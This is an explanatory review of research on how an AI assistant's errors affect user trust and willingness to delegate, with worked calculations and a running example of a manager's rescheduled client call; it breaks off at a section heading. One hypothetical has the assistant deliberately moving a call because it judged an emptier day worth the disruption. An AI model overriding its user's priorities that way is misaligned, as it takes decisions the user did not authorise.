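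The hope for a near-perfect answer has little relevance to her. That explanation depends on errors varying in size, such as a forecast being off by 2 or by 12, but her call either took place or fell through. If she only cares about how often meetings go ahead, the option most likely to be exactly right also has the fewest failures. The explanation would matter more if she used the assistant to forecast sales.

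An assistant that remembers corrections gives people less reason to think its mistakes are permanent. The manager can tell it never to move client calls without asking, and see whether it obeys. According to the learning explanation, she should forgive more if it does. But by the same reasoning, breaking the rule a week later would be worse than the original mistake, because it would confirm that correcting the assistant doesn't work. Memory also helps only if the assistant learns that something went wrong, which it may not if she quietly rebooks the call herself.

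Whether an AI assistant is the usual option depends on the task. Wide use of AI for writing emails doesn't make it normal to let an AI rearrange appointments unasked. If everyone in the manager's office lets an assistant do that, her colleagues may shrug off the lost call, and she might have to justify hiring a secretary instead. If she is the only one who has tried it, the same mistake will look like the result of an odd decision. The studies by Tariq and colleagues suggest that people will react less harshly as such assistants become normal, although they may still judge algorithms somewhat more harshly than humans.

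The tendency to generalise seems the most relevant to assistants of this kind, because they do many different tasks. A user who stops trusting a forecasting formula stops using it only for forecasts, but the manager may also rely on her assistant to draft letters, summarise reports and book flights, and she could stop using it for all of them because of one error. Conversation may make this more likely, since people are inclined to judge a system that talks like a person as if it were one. If she thinks of her assistant as a careless employee, she will expect carelessness in everything it does, even in tasks it has always done well.

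## What one failure does to trust, and how trust recovers

Someone who stops delegating after a single failure may be acting sensibly, without any bias against algorithms. Whether they are depends on how much harm a failure does and how much they already know about the assistant. Working out what an unbiased user would do gives a benchmark for judging people's actual reactions.

### When one failure is reason enough to stop

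Suppose the manager saves 5 minutes each time her assistant reschedules a meeting correctly, and loses 60 minutes in apologies and rebooking each time it gets one wrong. If it succeeds with probability p, her average gain from delegating one task is:

average gain in minutes = 5p − 60(1 − p)

The gain is positive only if p is above 60/65, or about 92%, so an assistant that got nine meetings in ten right would take more of her time than it saved.

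She doesn't know p, so she has to estimate it. Statisticians often represent such an estimate with a beta distribution, which spreads belief over all the possible success rates. Its shape depends on two numbers that work like counts of past successes and failures. Each new outcome adds 1 to the matching count, and the estimated success rate is the count of successes divided by the total. Someone who has never used the assistant still starts with both counts above zero, based on what she expects from its reputation or from similar products.

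The table compares a new user, who starts with counts of 19 and 1, with an experienced user, who starts with 49 and 1. Both then see one failure.

| | New user | Experienced user |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate before the failure | 19/20 (95%) | 49/50 (98%) |
| Estimated success rate after it | 19/21 (90%) | 49/51 (96%) |
| Expected gain per task before the failure | 1.8 minutes | 3.7 minutes |
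| Expected gain per task after it | −1.2 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Sensible choice | Stop | Continue |

The new user should stop delegating and the experienced user should continue, even though they saw the same failure and reasoned the same way. It would take four failures in a row to bring the experienced user below 92%. The new user would treat a secretary with the same record identically, so her decision to stop isn't evidence of algorithm aversion. To show bias, a researcher has to find a reaction stronger than this benchmark allows, or stronger than people's reaction to a human who makes the same mistake.

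The break-even rate also varies by task. If a mistake with an internal meeting loses the user only 10 minutes, delegating saves time on average when the success rate is above 10/15, or 67%. The new user should therefore still delegate those meetings at an estimated 90%. After one failure, it can make sense to stop delegating client calls but keep delegating the rest of the calendar.

### The hot stove effect

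A user who stops delegating no longer finds out how well the assistant performs, so nothing corrects her estimate if it is too low, whereas if it is too high, she keeps delegating and the failures soon lower it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the resulting bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. They show that anyone who learns by repeating what worked will tend to reject options that look worse at first than they are, especially risky and unfamiliar ones.

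Suppose 100 new users all start by estimating an assistant's success rate at 19/20, and it actually succeeds 97% of the time. It would save each of them about 3 minutes per task. But a failure on any of the first five tasks pushes a user's estimate below the break-even rate, and the chance of at least one failure in five tasks is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. About 14 of the 100 would therefore give up within five tasks on an assistant worth keeping, and they wouldn't discover their mistake because they had stopped using it.

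A user who thinks further ahead might keep delegating for a while after the failure. The break-even rate includes only the gain from the next task, but each attempt also provides information that could improve many later decisions. The new user expects to lose about a minute on her next attempt, and six successes in a row would bring her estimate back above 92%. With hundreds of meetings still to reschedule, she may find the experiment worth the expected loss of time. Denrell and March note that people who learn more slowly, or remember past results less reliably, are less prone to the hot stove effect, but they also stay longer with options that really are bad.

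Many experiments remove this obstacle to learning by showing participants how the algorithm did whether or not they used it. In the 40-round share-price experiment by Filiz and colleagues, 143 students learned after every round whether the algorithm had been right and how much they would have earned by always delegating to it. They knew from the start that it was right 70% of the time, while guessing would be right about half the time. They delegated 25% of their forecasts in the first five rounds, 42% in the next five and 51% in the last five. Nearly all the increase came in the first half of the experiment.

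Use of the algorithm doubled but stalled at about half, even with full information. People who see an assistant's results only when they delegate get less feedback. Once the manager moves her own meetings, she can't see which ones the assistant would have moved correctly.

### What people pay after one, three or five errors

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* reports a preregistered experiment in which 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants guessed the result of each attempt before seeing it and earned 10 cents for each correct guess.

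Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool. Each winner wrote a prompt and received 50 cents if the tool produced the right diagram. The researchers drew prices at random, as described earlier. The table compares participants' average bids with what the chance would be worth to a risk-neutral person (someone who cares only about average earnings) if the tool kept succeeding at the rate just shown.

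| Errors in ten attempts | Average bid | Risk-neutral value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

An increase from one error to five lowered the tool's value by 20 cents but the average bid by only 6 cents. The average bid was furthest below the tool's value, by 18 cents, among people who had seen the tool fail just once.

Those 18 cents don't measure the effect of one error, because no group saw a flawless tool and nobody knows what participants would have bid if they had. Success also depended on participants' own prompts, whereas the prompts in the demonstration came from a hypothetical person, so someone could have thought highly of the tool and still doubted their ability to instruct it. Participants may also have disliked the risk of paying and getting nothing.

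An unbiased learner with low initial expectations would have made the same bids. Suppose a participant started as if she had already seen 9 successes in 23 attempts, and then added the ten demonstrations. She would estimate the success rate at 18/33 after one error, 16/33 after three and 14/33 after five. Multiplied by 50 cents, these estimates give bids of 27, 24 and 21 cents. The experiment shows that each further error reduces what people will pay, but it doesn't show that they overreact to the first error.

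The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to do more damage than errors on hard ones, since a tool that fails at simple things seems less predictable. Average bids were 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could well be due to chance (p = .16). Their sample was large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 5 cents, so they may have missed a smaller effect. In a questionnaire, participants did expect AI to be slightly less useful after easy errors, as predicted. An exploratory analysis also found lower bids after five easy errors than after five hard ones among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI.

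This result weakens the earlier evidence that people judge errors on easy tasks more harshly. Most of that evidence concerns how accurate people think a system is, which may not affect how much they will pay to use it. The researchers suggest that people can accept a tool with unhumanlike weaknesses if they can see where those weaknesses lie. For example, a pocket calculator can't hold a conversation, but people still trust its arithmetic. The pattern was easy to spot in this experiment because all the errors fell at one end of the difficulty scale.

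### How far one outcome moves people's beliefs

Bids reflect both people's beliefs about a tool and their attitudes to risk. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*, measured the beliefs directly. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated AI on three tasks of ten questions each. The AI was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel-planning questions and 90% of questions about pictures. For every question, participants either let the AI answer or answered themselves, then saw whether the AI had been right and estimated its chance of being right next time.

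To work out how far each answer should have moved these estimates, the researchers asked participants before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. Suppose someone puts the AI at 80%, and says that a right answer would raise this to 82% and a wrong one would lower it to 72%. Under a beta distribution, she is reasoning like someone who has already seen nine answers.

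Participants moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the benchmark. If the new user in the earlier example reacted like this, one failure would lower her estimate from 95% to about 92.6% instead of 90.5%. That is just above the break-even rate of 92.3%, so she would keep delegating. But if she had already stopped, the same underreaction would make her slower to regain confidence.

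Such caution may be compatible with overreaction to an algorithm's mistakes, though the two seem to conflict. Biswas and colleagues estimated one rate of adjustment for successes and failures combined, so failures may have moved beliefs more than successes did. They also didn't compare the algorithm with a human adviser.

Beliefs about the AI strongly predicted delegation. Among people with the same beliefs about the AI, those who felt more confident in their own ability delegated less. Beliefs also carried over between unrelated tasks. Someone who ended one task rating the AI 10 points higher began the next about 3 points higher. At that rate, if the lost client call lowered the manager's confidence in her assistant's scheduling by 20 points, her confidence in its letters would start about 6 points lower.

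### Do failures count for more than successes?

Trust often falls quickly and recovers slowly. This pattern need not be unfair, because the benchmark shows it too. From a starting estimate of 19/20, one failure lowers the benchmark by 4.5 percentage points, while one success raises it by only 0.2, because a person who already expects success learns little from seeing it.

To find out whether people give failures extra weight on top of this, Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, let the two counts grow by different amounts:

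trust = a / (a + b), where each success adds s to a and each failure adds f to b

Guo and Yang fitted this model to the ratings of 39 people who had steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' warnings about threats in photographs. The warnings were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most of them, f was larger than s, so failures affected trust more than successes did. The model predicted their ratings with a typical error of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. Guo and Yang think their model did better partly because it has an early failure lower trust more than a later one, whereas the older models give every failure the same effect.

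Extra weight on failures can keep trust too low permanently. If the system succeeds at a constant rate r, trust in the model eventually settles at:

long-run trust = r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

Guo and Yang illustrate their model with s = 20 and f = 50, so each failure counts two and a half times as heavily as each success. An assistant that succeeds 95% of the time would end up with trust of 19 / (19 + 2.5), or about 88%. If the manager treated that figure as its success rate, she would refuse to delegate, although delegating would save her nearly 2 minutes per task. The assistant would have to succeed about 97% of the time before her trust passed the break-even rate. More experience wouldn't help her, because she would keep giving failures the extra weight.

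Most participants' trust followed the drones' performance and then levelled off, but Guo and Yang also found "oscillators", whose trust swung widely throughout, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. Four of the 39 participants reported very low trust almost all the time. One failure makes little difference to such people, who hardly trusted the system beforehand. With so few participants, the proportions are only a rough guide to other users.

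### Early errors and late errors

Under the benchmark, a failure should matter less to someone who has already seen a long record of performance. In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) tested this with 208 people, who assessed each of 14 legal cases before and after receiving advice from an algorithm. The algorithm performed well overall but made an error either early or late in the sequence. Participants' stated trust fell significantly whether the error came early or late, and soon recovered. Their reliance on the advice fell significantly only after an early error, and it also recovered.

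After a late error, people said they trusted the algorithm less but didn't follow it significantly less, so a researcher who had asked only about trust would have overestimated how much the error changed their behavior. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* describes a study of the timing of AI errors, despite its title. It likewise reports that users forgive late errors more readily than early ones, even if the system is accurate after the early ones.

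Kahr and colleagues suggest that good performance builds trust, which makes people more tolerant of an occasional error. Counting successes and failures gives the same result. The same failure lowered the new user's estimate by 4.5 points and the experienced user's by less than 2. Reacting more strongly to early errors is therefore roughly right if people have only the early record to go on.

This helps explain why short experiments can make people seem unforgiving. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, tracked trust in a financial adviser over three rounds, so any error came early, and found that trust fell substantially after a single error. The manager's reaction to the lost client call should likewise depend on whether it came in her assistant's first week or after a year of good work.

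### Confident errors

An error may also damage trust more if the system gave no warning of it. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its stated confidence. For each question, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and then learned whether the AI was correct. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

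For a control group, the simulated AI was right about 70% of the time, and its confidence was generally higher when it was right (45% to 85%) than when it was wrong (20% to 55%). These participants saw around 18 wrong answers and still learned to bet more over the game. Another group saw ten questions like the control group's, then five wrong answers in a row given with at least 70% confidence, then 45 more questions like the first ten. This group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the control group. A run of five right answers given with low confidence also reduced bets, but by less.

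The researchers then varied the number of confident errors. All the figures in the table are in cents.

| Confident errors in a row | Estimated change in bets | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 5 | −1.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 7 | −1.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 9 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 |

One confident error had no statistically significant effect (p = .24), but three or more did. Bets hardly recovered, even though the AI behaved normally for the rest of the game. People did get better again at judging its answers. Those who had seen nine confident errors judged 72% of answers correctly up to question 40 and 84% afterwards, but they still bet less money on the AI and earned less as a result.

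Participants in this game could bet that the AI was right or that it was wrong, so a low bet shows that they were unsure whether its answers were correct, which isn't quite the same as refusing to rely on it. That uncertainty spread to other subjects. When the AI made confident errors only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents for that subject and by 0.53 cents for the other.

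In the control group, frequent errors did little harm to trust as long as low confidence gave people some warning. If the manager's assistant had marked the Friday slot as doubtful, she could have checked it with the client, and might have thought the assistant sensibly cautious even if the slot was wrong.

### How quickly trust comes back

Kahr and colleagues found a rapid recovery, while Dhuliawala and colleagues found almost none. The most obvious difference is how severe the failures were, since an occasional error in an otherwise good record is easier to dismiss than five confident errors in a row. What a study measures may also matter. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US (PNNL, 2025) describes an experiment in which people rated a language model's answers to trivia questions. Their trust in the model fell immediately after an error and recovered far more slowly than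 their ratings of how reliable its answers were. Some said they still distrusted it despite its later accuracy.

People may therefore accept a system's answers again well before they say they trust it. This is fairly good news for delegation, because the manager can let the assistant book meetings again while still being wary of it. But accepting an answer after reading it is less risky than letting a system act unsupervised, so the slower recovery of overall trust may be a better indication of whether people will delegate again.

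Better performance also restores trust only if users notice it. Pareek et al. (2024) point out that people who know less than the system about a subject may be unable to tell that its accuracy has improved, and that even a visible improvement often fails to restore trust fully. The manager can easily see whether a meeting took place, but she would find it much harder to tell whether summaries of long reports had become more accurate unless she read the reports.

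All these recoveries happened within a single session. The betting game lasted less than seven minutes on average, and Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might soften people's reactions.

### Apologies, explanations and promises

Developers can also try to win back trust by changing what a system says after it fails. Most research on this has studied robots. In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had participants work with a robot that repeatedly made mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise to do better. Participants then judged the robot's ability, its integrity (whether it keeps to sound principles) and its benevolence (whether it means well).

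None of the four responses fully restored the robot's overall trustworthiness after repeated mistakes. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well. They restored participants' belief that the robot meant well, but not their belief in its ability or integrity. Denials were consistently the least effective.

The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), an article about the experiment, reports that 240 people took part and that the robot made three mistakes. Robert says the results support the adage "three strikes and you're out". They don't establish three as a general limit, because the robot had done little else to offset its mistakes. People might still trust an assistant after more than three mistakes if it had 50 earlier successes. Esterwood gives a more widely relevant warning in the article, that a robot that has learned from its mistakes may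 never get the chance to show it because people have stopped working with it. This is another example of the hot stove effect.

Verbal attempts to repair trust achieve little, even after fewer mistakes. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports on Esterwood and Robert's meta-analysis of 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Each study compared an attempt at repair with saying nothing. The attempts had a statistically significant effect, but Esterwood calls it too small to be "practically meaningful". Apologies and explanations worked best. In PNNL's experiment with a language model, trust recovered at the same rate under all three repair strategies tested.

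The timing of an apology or promise can greatly affect whether it restores trust. *When Should a Robot Apologize* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) describes an experiment in which a robot made a mistake and later offered to lead people to an exit in an emergency. Only 40% followed it if it had apologised or made a promise straight after the mistake, compared with 79% if it did so during the emergency, when they had to decide whether to follow. Greetings and other neutral remarks didn't restore trust, so the content mattered as well as the timing. The reason for the difference was unclear, and people looking for a way out may be unusually open to reassurance. Still, the result suggests that an AI assistant that made a mistake when rescheduling a client call might do better to mention it the next time it offers to reschedule one.

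People may also respond differently to a mistake than to a deliberate decision. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compares trust repair after each, both between people and between people and robots. If the assistant says that it misread the client's travel dates, the manager may see the lost call as a slip. If it says that it decided an emptier Thursday was worth the disruption, she may doubt that it shares her priorities.

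Under the benchmark, an apology shouldn't change the manager's estimate, because it isn't evidence of how often the assistant will succeed. An explanation can change it if it gives her reason to think the cause is gone. Suppose the assistant couldn't see the client's travel dates but now can, so the new user counts the failure as half. Her estimate becomes 19/20.5, or 92.7%, which is just enough to justify delegating the next call. If that call fails for the same reason, she no longer has grounds to count the first failure as half.

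## Letting users adjust or overrule the output

Outcome control, the power to change or overrule an algorithm's output, lets users act on their doubts, whereas apologies and explanations leave them waiting to see whether the system fails again. In forecasting experiments, this control has made people much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm, although it also lets them make good forecasts worse.

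### A small say in each forecast

In the 2015 experiments, people had to accept all of a model's forecasts or none. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; in print 2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested what happens when people can use the forecasts but adjust them.

In Study 1, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real American high-school students had ranked on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. They read that a statistical model, built from the records of thousands of students, also predicted these rankings and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy, and most had to choose beforehand between the model's forecasts and their own. The researchers varied what people who chose the model's forecasts could do with them.

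Study 2 repeated the task online with 816 people and tighter limits.

| Power over the model's forecasts | Chose the model, Study 1 | Chose the model, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Change each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Change each by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Change each by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |
| Overrule any 10 of the 20 | 73% | – |

Cutting the permitted change from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference. Since the model typically missed by 17.5 percentiles, a change of 2 could hardly ever fix a bad forecast. People also changed forecasts by less than they were allowed to, moving them by 5 percentiles on average when the limit was 10 and by 1.3 when it was 2. They seem to have wanted some say in the result more than the power to prevent large errors. Dietvorst and his co-authors did not test limits below 2 percentiles or above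 10, and the effect may weaken if the permitted change becomes trivial.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found much the same on a different task. Participants predicted how many bicycles people would hire in a given hour, and could choose to use a model that was off by about 80 on average. Of those who could not change its predictions, 51% chose the model, compared with 74% of those who could change each prediction by up to 50. The researchers preregistered the study, which makes the agreement more convincing.

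### Staying with the model after feedback

People in Studies 1 and 2 chose before they had used the model. Study 3 tested whether people would stay with the model after using it and learning how far off their forecasts had been. For the first ten forecasts, half of the 818 participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could change each one by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely. They then learned their average error and their earnings, and picked a method for ten more forecasts. Everyone could choose the model alone, their own judgment alone, or the model with changes, which were limited to 10 percentiles for some people and unlimited for others.

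In every group, more than 80% of people chose to use the model in some form. The first and last rows of the table are approximate because they come from the numbers of people in the paper's statistical tests.

| Choice for the second round | Could change forecasts in the first round | Could not |
|---|---|---|
| Model with changes | 52% | 73% |
| Model unchanged | 30% | 12% |
| Own forecasts only | 18% | 15% |

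Those who had been able to change the model's forecasts were more than twice as likely to choose the unchanged model afterwards. They also rated the model higher relative to themselves. Being able to change the forecasts may have improved their opinion of the model, but a footnote in the paper gives another possible reason. People who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they received no feedback on their own accuracy and could keep believing they would do better than the model.

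The last row of the table shows that about as many people gave up the model in one group as in the other, so control in the first round made little difference to whether they kept using it. Everyone could choose an adjustable model in the second round, and most did. Study 3 had no group without this option, so it can't show how many people would have given up the model if they could only have used it unchanged.

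### Told about errors, or watching them

None of the three studies shows what happens after someone watches an algorithm fail badly. Participants in Studies 1 and 2 read a single figure for the model's average error. In Study 3, the feedback was an average over ten forecasts, so no single miss stood out. The manager, by contrast, knows which call her assistant lost and why.

Learning only the model's average error may still have discouraged people from choosing it. Among those who couldn't change its forecasts, 32% and 47% chose the model, not far above the 24% and 43% who chose it after watching it perform in Studies 1 and 3b of the 2015 paper. The comparison is loose because the tasks and samples differ, but it fits the earlier suggestion that some of the original effect came from learning how inaccurate the model was.

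### People want to adjust human forecasts too

Letting people adjust forecasts makes them more willing to use those from a human as well as those from an algorithm, so it isn't a specific cure for algorithm aversion. In another experiment, Dietvorst and his co-authors had 2,014 people choose between their own forecasts and those of either the model or an earlier participant. They told people that the model or earlier participant was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Allowing changes of up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the model from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the other person from 21% to 41%. The two increases did not differ significantly.

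People who dislike committing to anyone's judgment before seeing it would behave this way even if they had nothing against algorithms. The manager might also want to check a new secretary's changes to her calendar.

A more direct comparison suggests that people are slightly more likely to choose an algorithm over another person when they can adjust the estimate. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, the same maths-test task. Participants chose between estimates from a statistical model and from another person, rather than between an algorithm and themselves, and they knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. When they couldn't change the chosen estimate, they picked the model 66% of the time. When they could change it, whichever source it came from, they picked the model 7 percentage points more often.

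That increase is less certain than it looks. Each person chose four times, and the reported p-value of .01 is about what one would get by treating all 1,168 choices as independent, which overstates the precision. People who could change the estimates also knew they would get their preferred source only 60% of the time, so their choice mattered less. The experiment is stronger evidence that most people preferred the algorithm even when they couldn't change its output, at least before seeing any feedback.

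### Control over the process

Users can also influence how an algorithm works before it produces anything, which is called process control. The manager uses it if she tells her assistant never to move client calls, or gives it access to her clients' travel dates. Rejecting a particular change to her calendar would be outcome control.

The evidence for process control is mixed. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, repeated an earlier test of outcome control on two online platforms, adding new conditions, and only partly confirmed its benefit. Letting people choose the training algorithm, which builds the model from data, made them more willing to use the result, but letting them change the input factors did not. People with both process and outcome control were no more willing to use the result than people with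 only one.

Two other experiments also found little benefit from control over inputs. One, with 1,840 people on Mechanical Turk, let some of them choose which data the algorithm used, and this did not reduce their aversion after they had seen it perform. In the other, 157 students in Germany forecast share prices and chose between their own forecasts and a computer's:

- 44% chose the computer when they had no influence over it.
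- 58% chose it when they could set how heavily it weighed market sentiment, one of its four main inputs.
- 69% chose it when they could change each of its forecasts by up to €5.

Each group had only about 52 people, so the 14-point gain from setting the weight could be due to chance, as could the difference between that group and the one that could change the forecasts. The experiment therefore supports the idea that outcome control helps, but it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit from process control.

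The instructions users give an assistant may matter more to them than these settings did to participants. A rule against moving client calls would clearly prevent the mistake the manager has just seen, while the effects of changing one input's weight are hard to foresee. Participants in these experiments could not write a rule aimed at a particular mistake, so the results may underestimate the value of process control to someone who knows what went wrong.

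Understanding an algorithm appears to do less than controlling it to make people willing to use it. Bohlen and colleagues also showed some participants graphs of how temperature, time of day and the other inputs affected the model's predictions. Of those who saw the graphs, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They suggest that people may have looked at the graphs without working through them. The graphs also described the model in general and didn't explain any particular prediction, so they are a poor guide to how people would respond to an assistant that explained why it moved a particular call.

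### What adjustment costs in accuracy

*Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) describes algorithmic decision-making as an exchange in which people give up control for better outcomes. Letting them keep some control can reduce the improvement. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, final predictions were off by 17.4 percentiles when people had to accept the estimate and 18.0 when they could change it. People changed 63% of the estimates and, on balance, made them worse.

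People were also worse at correcting the least accurate estimates. Sele and Chugunova found that people changed 60% of the least accurate quarter, which were at least 26 percentiles from the truth, compared with 64% of the rest. When people did change an estimate, they moved it by an average of 9.6 percentiles in the least accurate quarter and 11.3 in the rest. This held whether the estimate came from the model or a person.

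The task may explain much of this. Participants saw only the facts that the model had used, and Sele and Chugunova gave them no feedback on accuracy. A student profile that misled the model probably also misled the person checking it. Dietvorst and his co-authors point out that large changes can improve forecasts when people have important information that an algorithm lacks. If the manager knows that a client will be on a plane on Friday and the assistant doesn't, she can spot an error of a kind that Sele and Chugunova's participants couldn't have spotted, however careful they were.

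Whether adjustment lowers accuracy overall also depends on what people would do without it. In the second round of Study 3, average errors were:

| Method chosen | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Model with changes of up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model with unlimited changes | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

Combining these errors with the choices in Study 2 gives a rough estimate of the trade-off. If 47% of people use a model they can't change and the rest work alone, their average error is 0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5, or about 21.5. If 71% use a model they can change by up to 10 percentiles, the average falls to 0.71 × 17.9 + 0.29 × 24.5, or about 19.8. With the same uptake but unlimited changes, it would be about 21.5, because the larger errors from unlimited changes would cancel out the benefit of more people using the model. These estimates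 don't account for differences between the people who chose each method, but they show why Dietvorst and colleagues recommend limiting the changes. People were about as satisfied with limited changes as with unlimited ones.

Some people do improve on a model. In the bicycle experiment, 68 of the 280 participants were more accurate than the model, and all but one of those 68 had seen its predictions.

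### Automatic execution with a veto

In all these experiments the algorithm produced a number. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) tested a program closer to an agent that acts. Over ten weeks, 742 people in the UK managed £50 of experimental money, and the researchers paid 100 of them the final value of their portfolios. One group had no help. Another received weekly advice suited to their attitude to risk but had to make the trades themselves. For the third, the program made the recommended trades automatically each week unless the user overruled it.

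The researchers measured how far each person's portfolio fell short of the best one for their attitude to risk. They expressed the shortfall as a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum someone would value as highly as a risky investment.

| | No help | Advice only | Automatic, with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss from poor choices | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |
| Held only the cash-like asset in the final week | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |
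| Visited the platform in the final week | 36% | 42% | 56% |

Automatic execution did better largely because people who did nothing still got a sensible portfolio. For the same reason, the second row of the table is hard to read as a measure of trust. Someone who had lost interest in the automatic program would stay invested, just like someone who fully trusted it, while someone who ignored the advice would miss out on its benefits. The visits show that many people were still paying attention. About two-thirds of those in the automatic group who used the platform did so to check or confirm the program's choice, and the rest did so to change it.

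Investors who could overrule the automatic program replaced its portfolio with a worse one in about 10% of weeks. One investor emailed the researchers about plans to overrule the program because it didn't buy an asset that looked attractive. But a mixture of the other three assets paid more than that asset in every possible outcome.

In the week after every risky asset lost most of its value, people with the automatic program who used the platform also departed further from its recommendation, although the program had not necessarily made a mistake. The increase was about as large as if someone who otherwise followed the program had moved 16% of their money from one asset to another. No similar effect appeared among people who only received advice. Lambrecht and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that people may express disappointment by overruling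 a system more while continuing to use it.

The experiment doesn't show whether people accepted automatic execution because they could overrule it, since no group had automatic execution without a veto. The offer of help from a program didn't attract more people either, as about 80% of each group signed up for the ten weeks.

### Previewing, approving and undoing

An agent that acts can give its user several kinds of control, which differ in timing and in what happens if the user does nothing. A preview shows the manager that the assistant is about to move the client call to Friday. If the move also requires her approval, the call stays on Thursday until she agrees. With a veto like the one in the investment experiment, the call moves unless she objects in time. Undo lets her reverse the move after it happens.

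People who can change a forecast before it counts get a preview and something like the power to approve it. The condition in which they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts is the closest match to using an assistant, because a small adjustment can't correct many of an assistant's actions. Moving the manager's Friday call from two o'clock to half past two doesn't help if the client will still be on the plane. If people mainly want some say, as Study 2 suggests, letting her make such small changes might make her more willing to use the assistant without preventing the failures that worry her.

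None of the forecasting studies let people take back a forecast after learning the answer, and investors could not reverse a trade after seeing the week's returns, so the results are little help in judging the effect of undo. The usual terms can obscure this gap. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, define outcome control as the ability to appeal or modify a model's predictions, which covers action both before and after a decision. Xia, Tomaino and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: Ex-Post Human-in-the-Loop Appeal Process*, distinguish human oversight before a decision reaches the person it affects from an appeal afterwards. Like undo, an appeal comes after the decision, but it is a request for somebody to reconsider, whereas an undo button works at once.

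The earlier example of the manager's time shows how approval and undo could change the decision to delegate. A correctly rescheduled meeting saves 5 minutes and a failure costs 60. Suppose that checking each proposal takes a minute, that the user never rejects a good one, and that a mistake caught at this stage costs nothing more. If p is the assistant's success rate and d is the share of its mistakes that the user catches, then:

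average gain with approval = 5p − 60(1 − p)(1 − d) − 1

With undo, the user spends no time checking beforehand. Suppose that reversing a mistake takes 5 minutes if the user notices it in time, and that a mistake noticed too late still takes up 60 minutes. Suppose also that users catch half of the mistakes under either arrangement. The table uses the new and experienced users from the earlier example, each of whom has just seen one failure.

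| Average gain per task, in minutes | New user (90% expected success) | Experienced user (96%) |
|---|---|---|
| No control | −1.2 | 2.5 |
| Approval | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Undo | 1.4 | 3.5 |

One failure gave the new user good enough reason to stop delegating without any check, but not to stop delegating when she could approve or undo the assistant's actions. Approval also reduces the hot stove effect, because she still sees what the assistant would do, and its good proposals can restore her confidence at little risk. For the experienced user, approval is barely worth the time it takes.

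The ranking of approval and undo depends on the invented figures, but the calculation shows how much the user's ability to spot mistakes matters. The new user has to catch about 38% of them for approval to be worthwhile. Sele and Chugunova's participants, who rarely knew which estimates were wrong, might not have managed that. A wrong proposal can also influence the person checking it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system, and incorrect support affected their judgments. If the assistant proposes Friday as though it had checked that the client was free, the manager may approve the change without remembering the flight. She would have a better chance of catching the mistake if the assistant also showed the client's travel dates or said it couldn't see them.

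The usefulness of an undo button depends more on how soon she learns of the change. Moving the call back to Thursday restores the calendar entry, but the call can take place then only if the client is still free. If the assistant made the change on Monday and told her immediately, she would have about three days to reverse it. If she found out when the client didn't answer on Friday, the button would be no use to her because Thursday would have passed.

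## When the failed action was not requested

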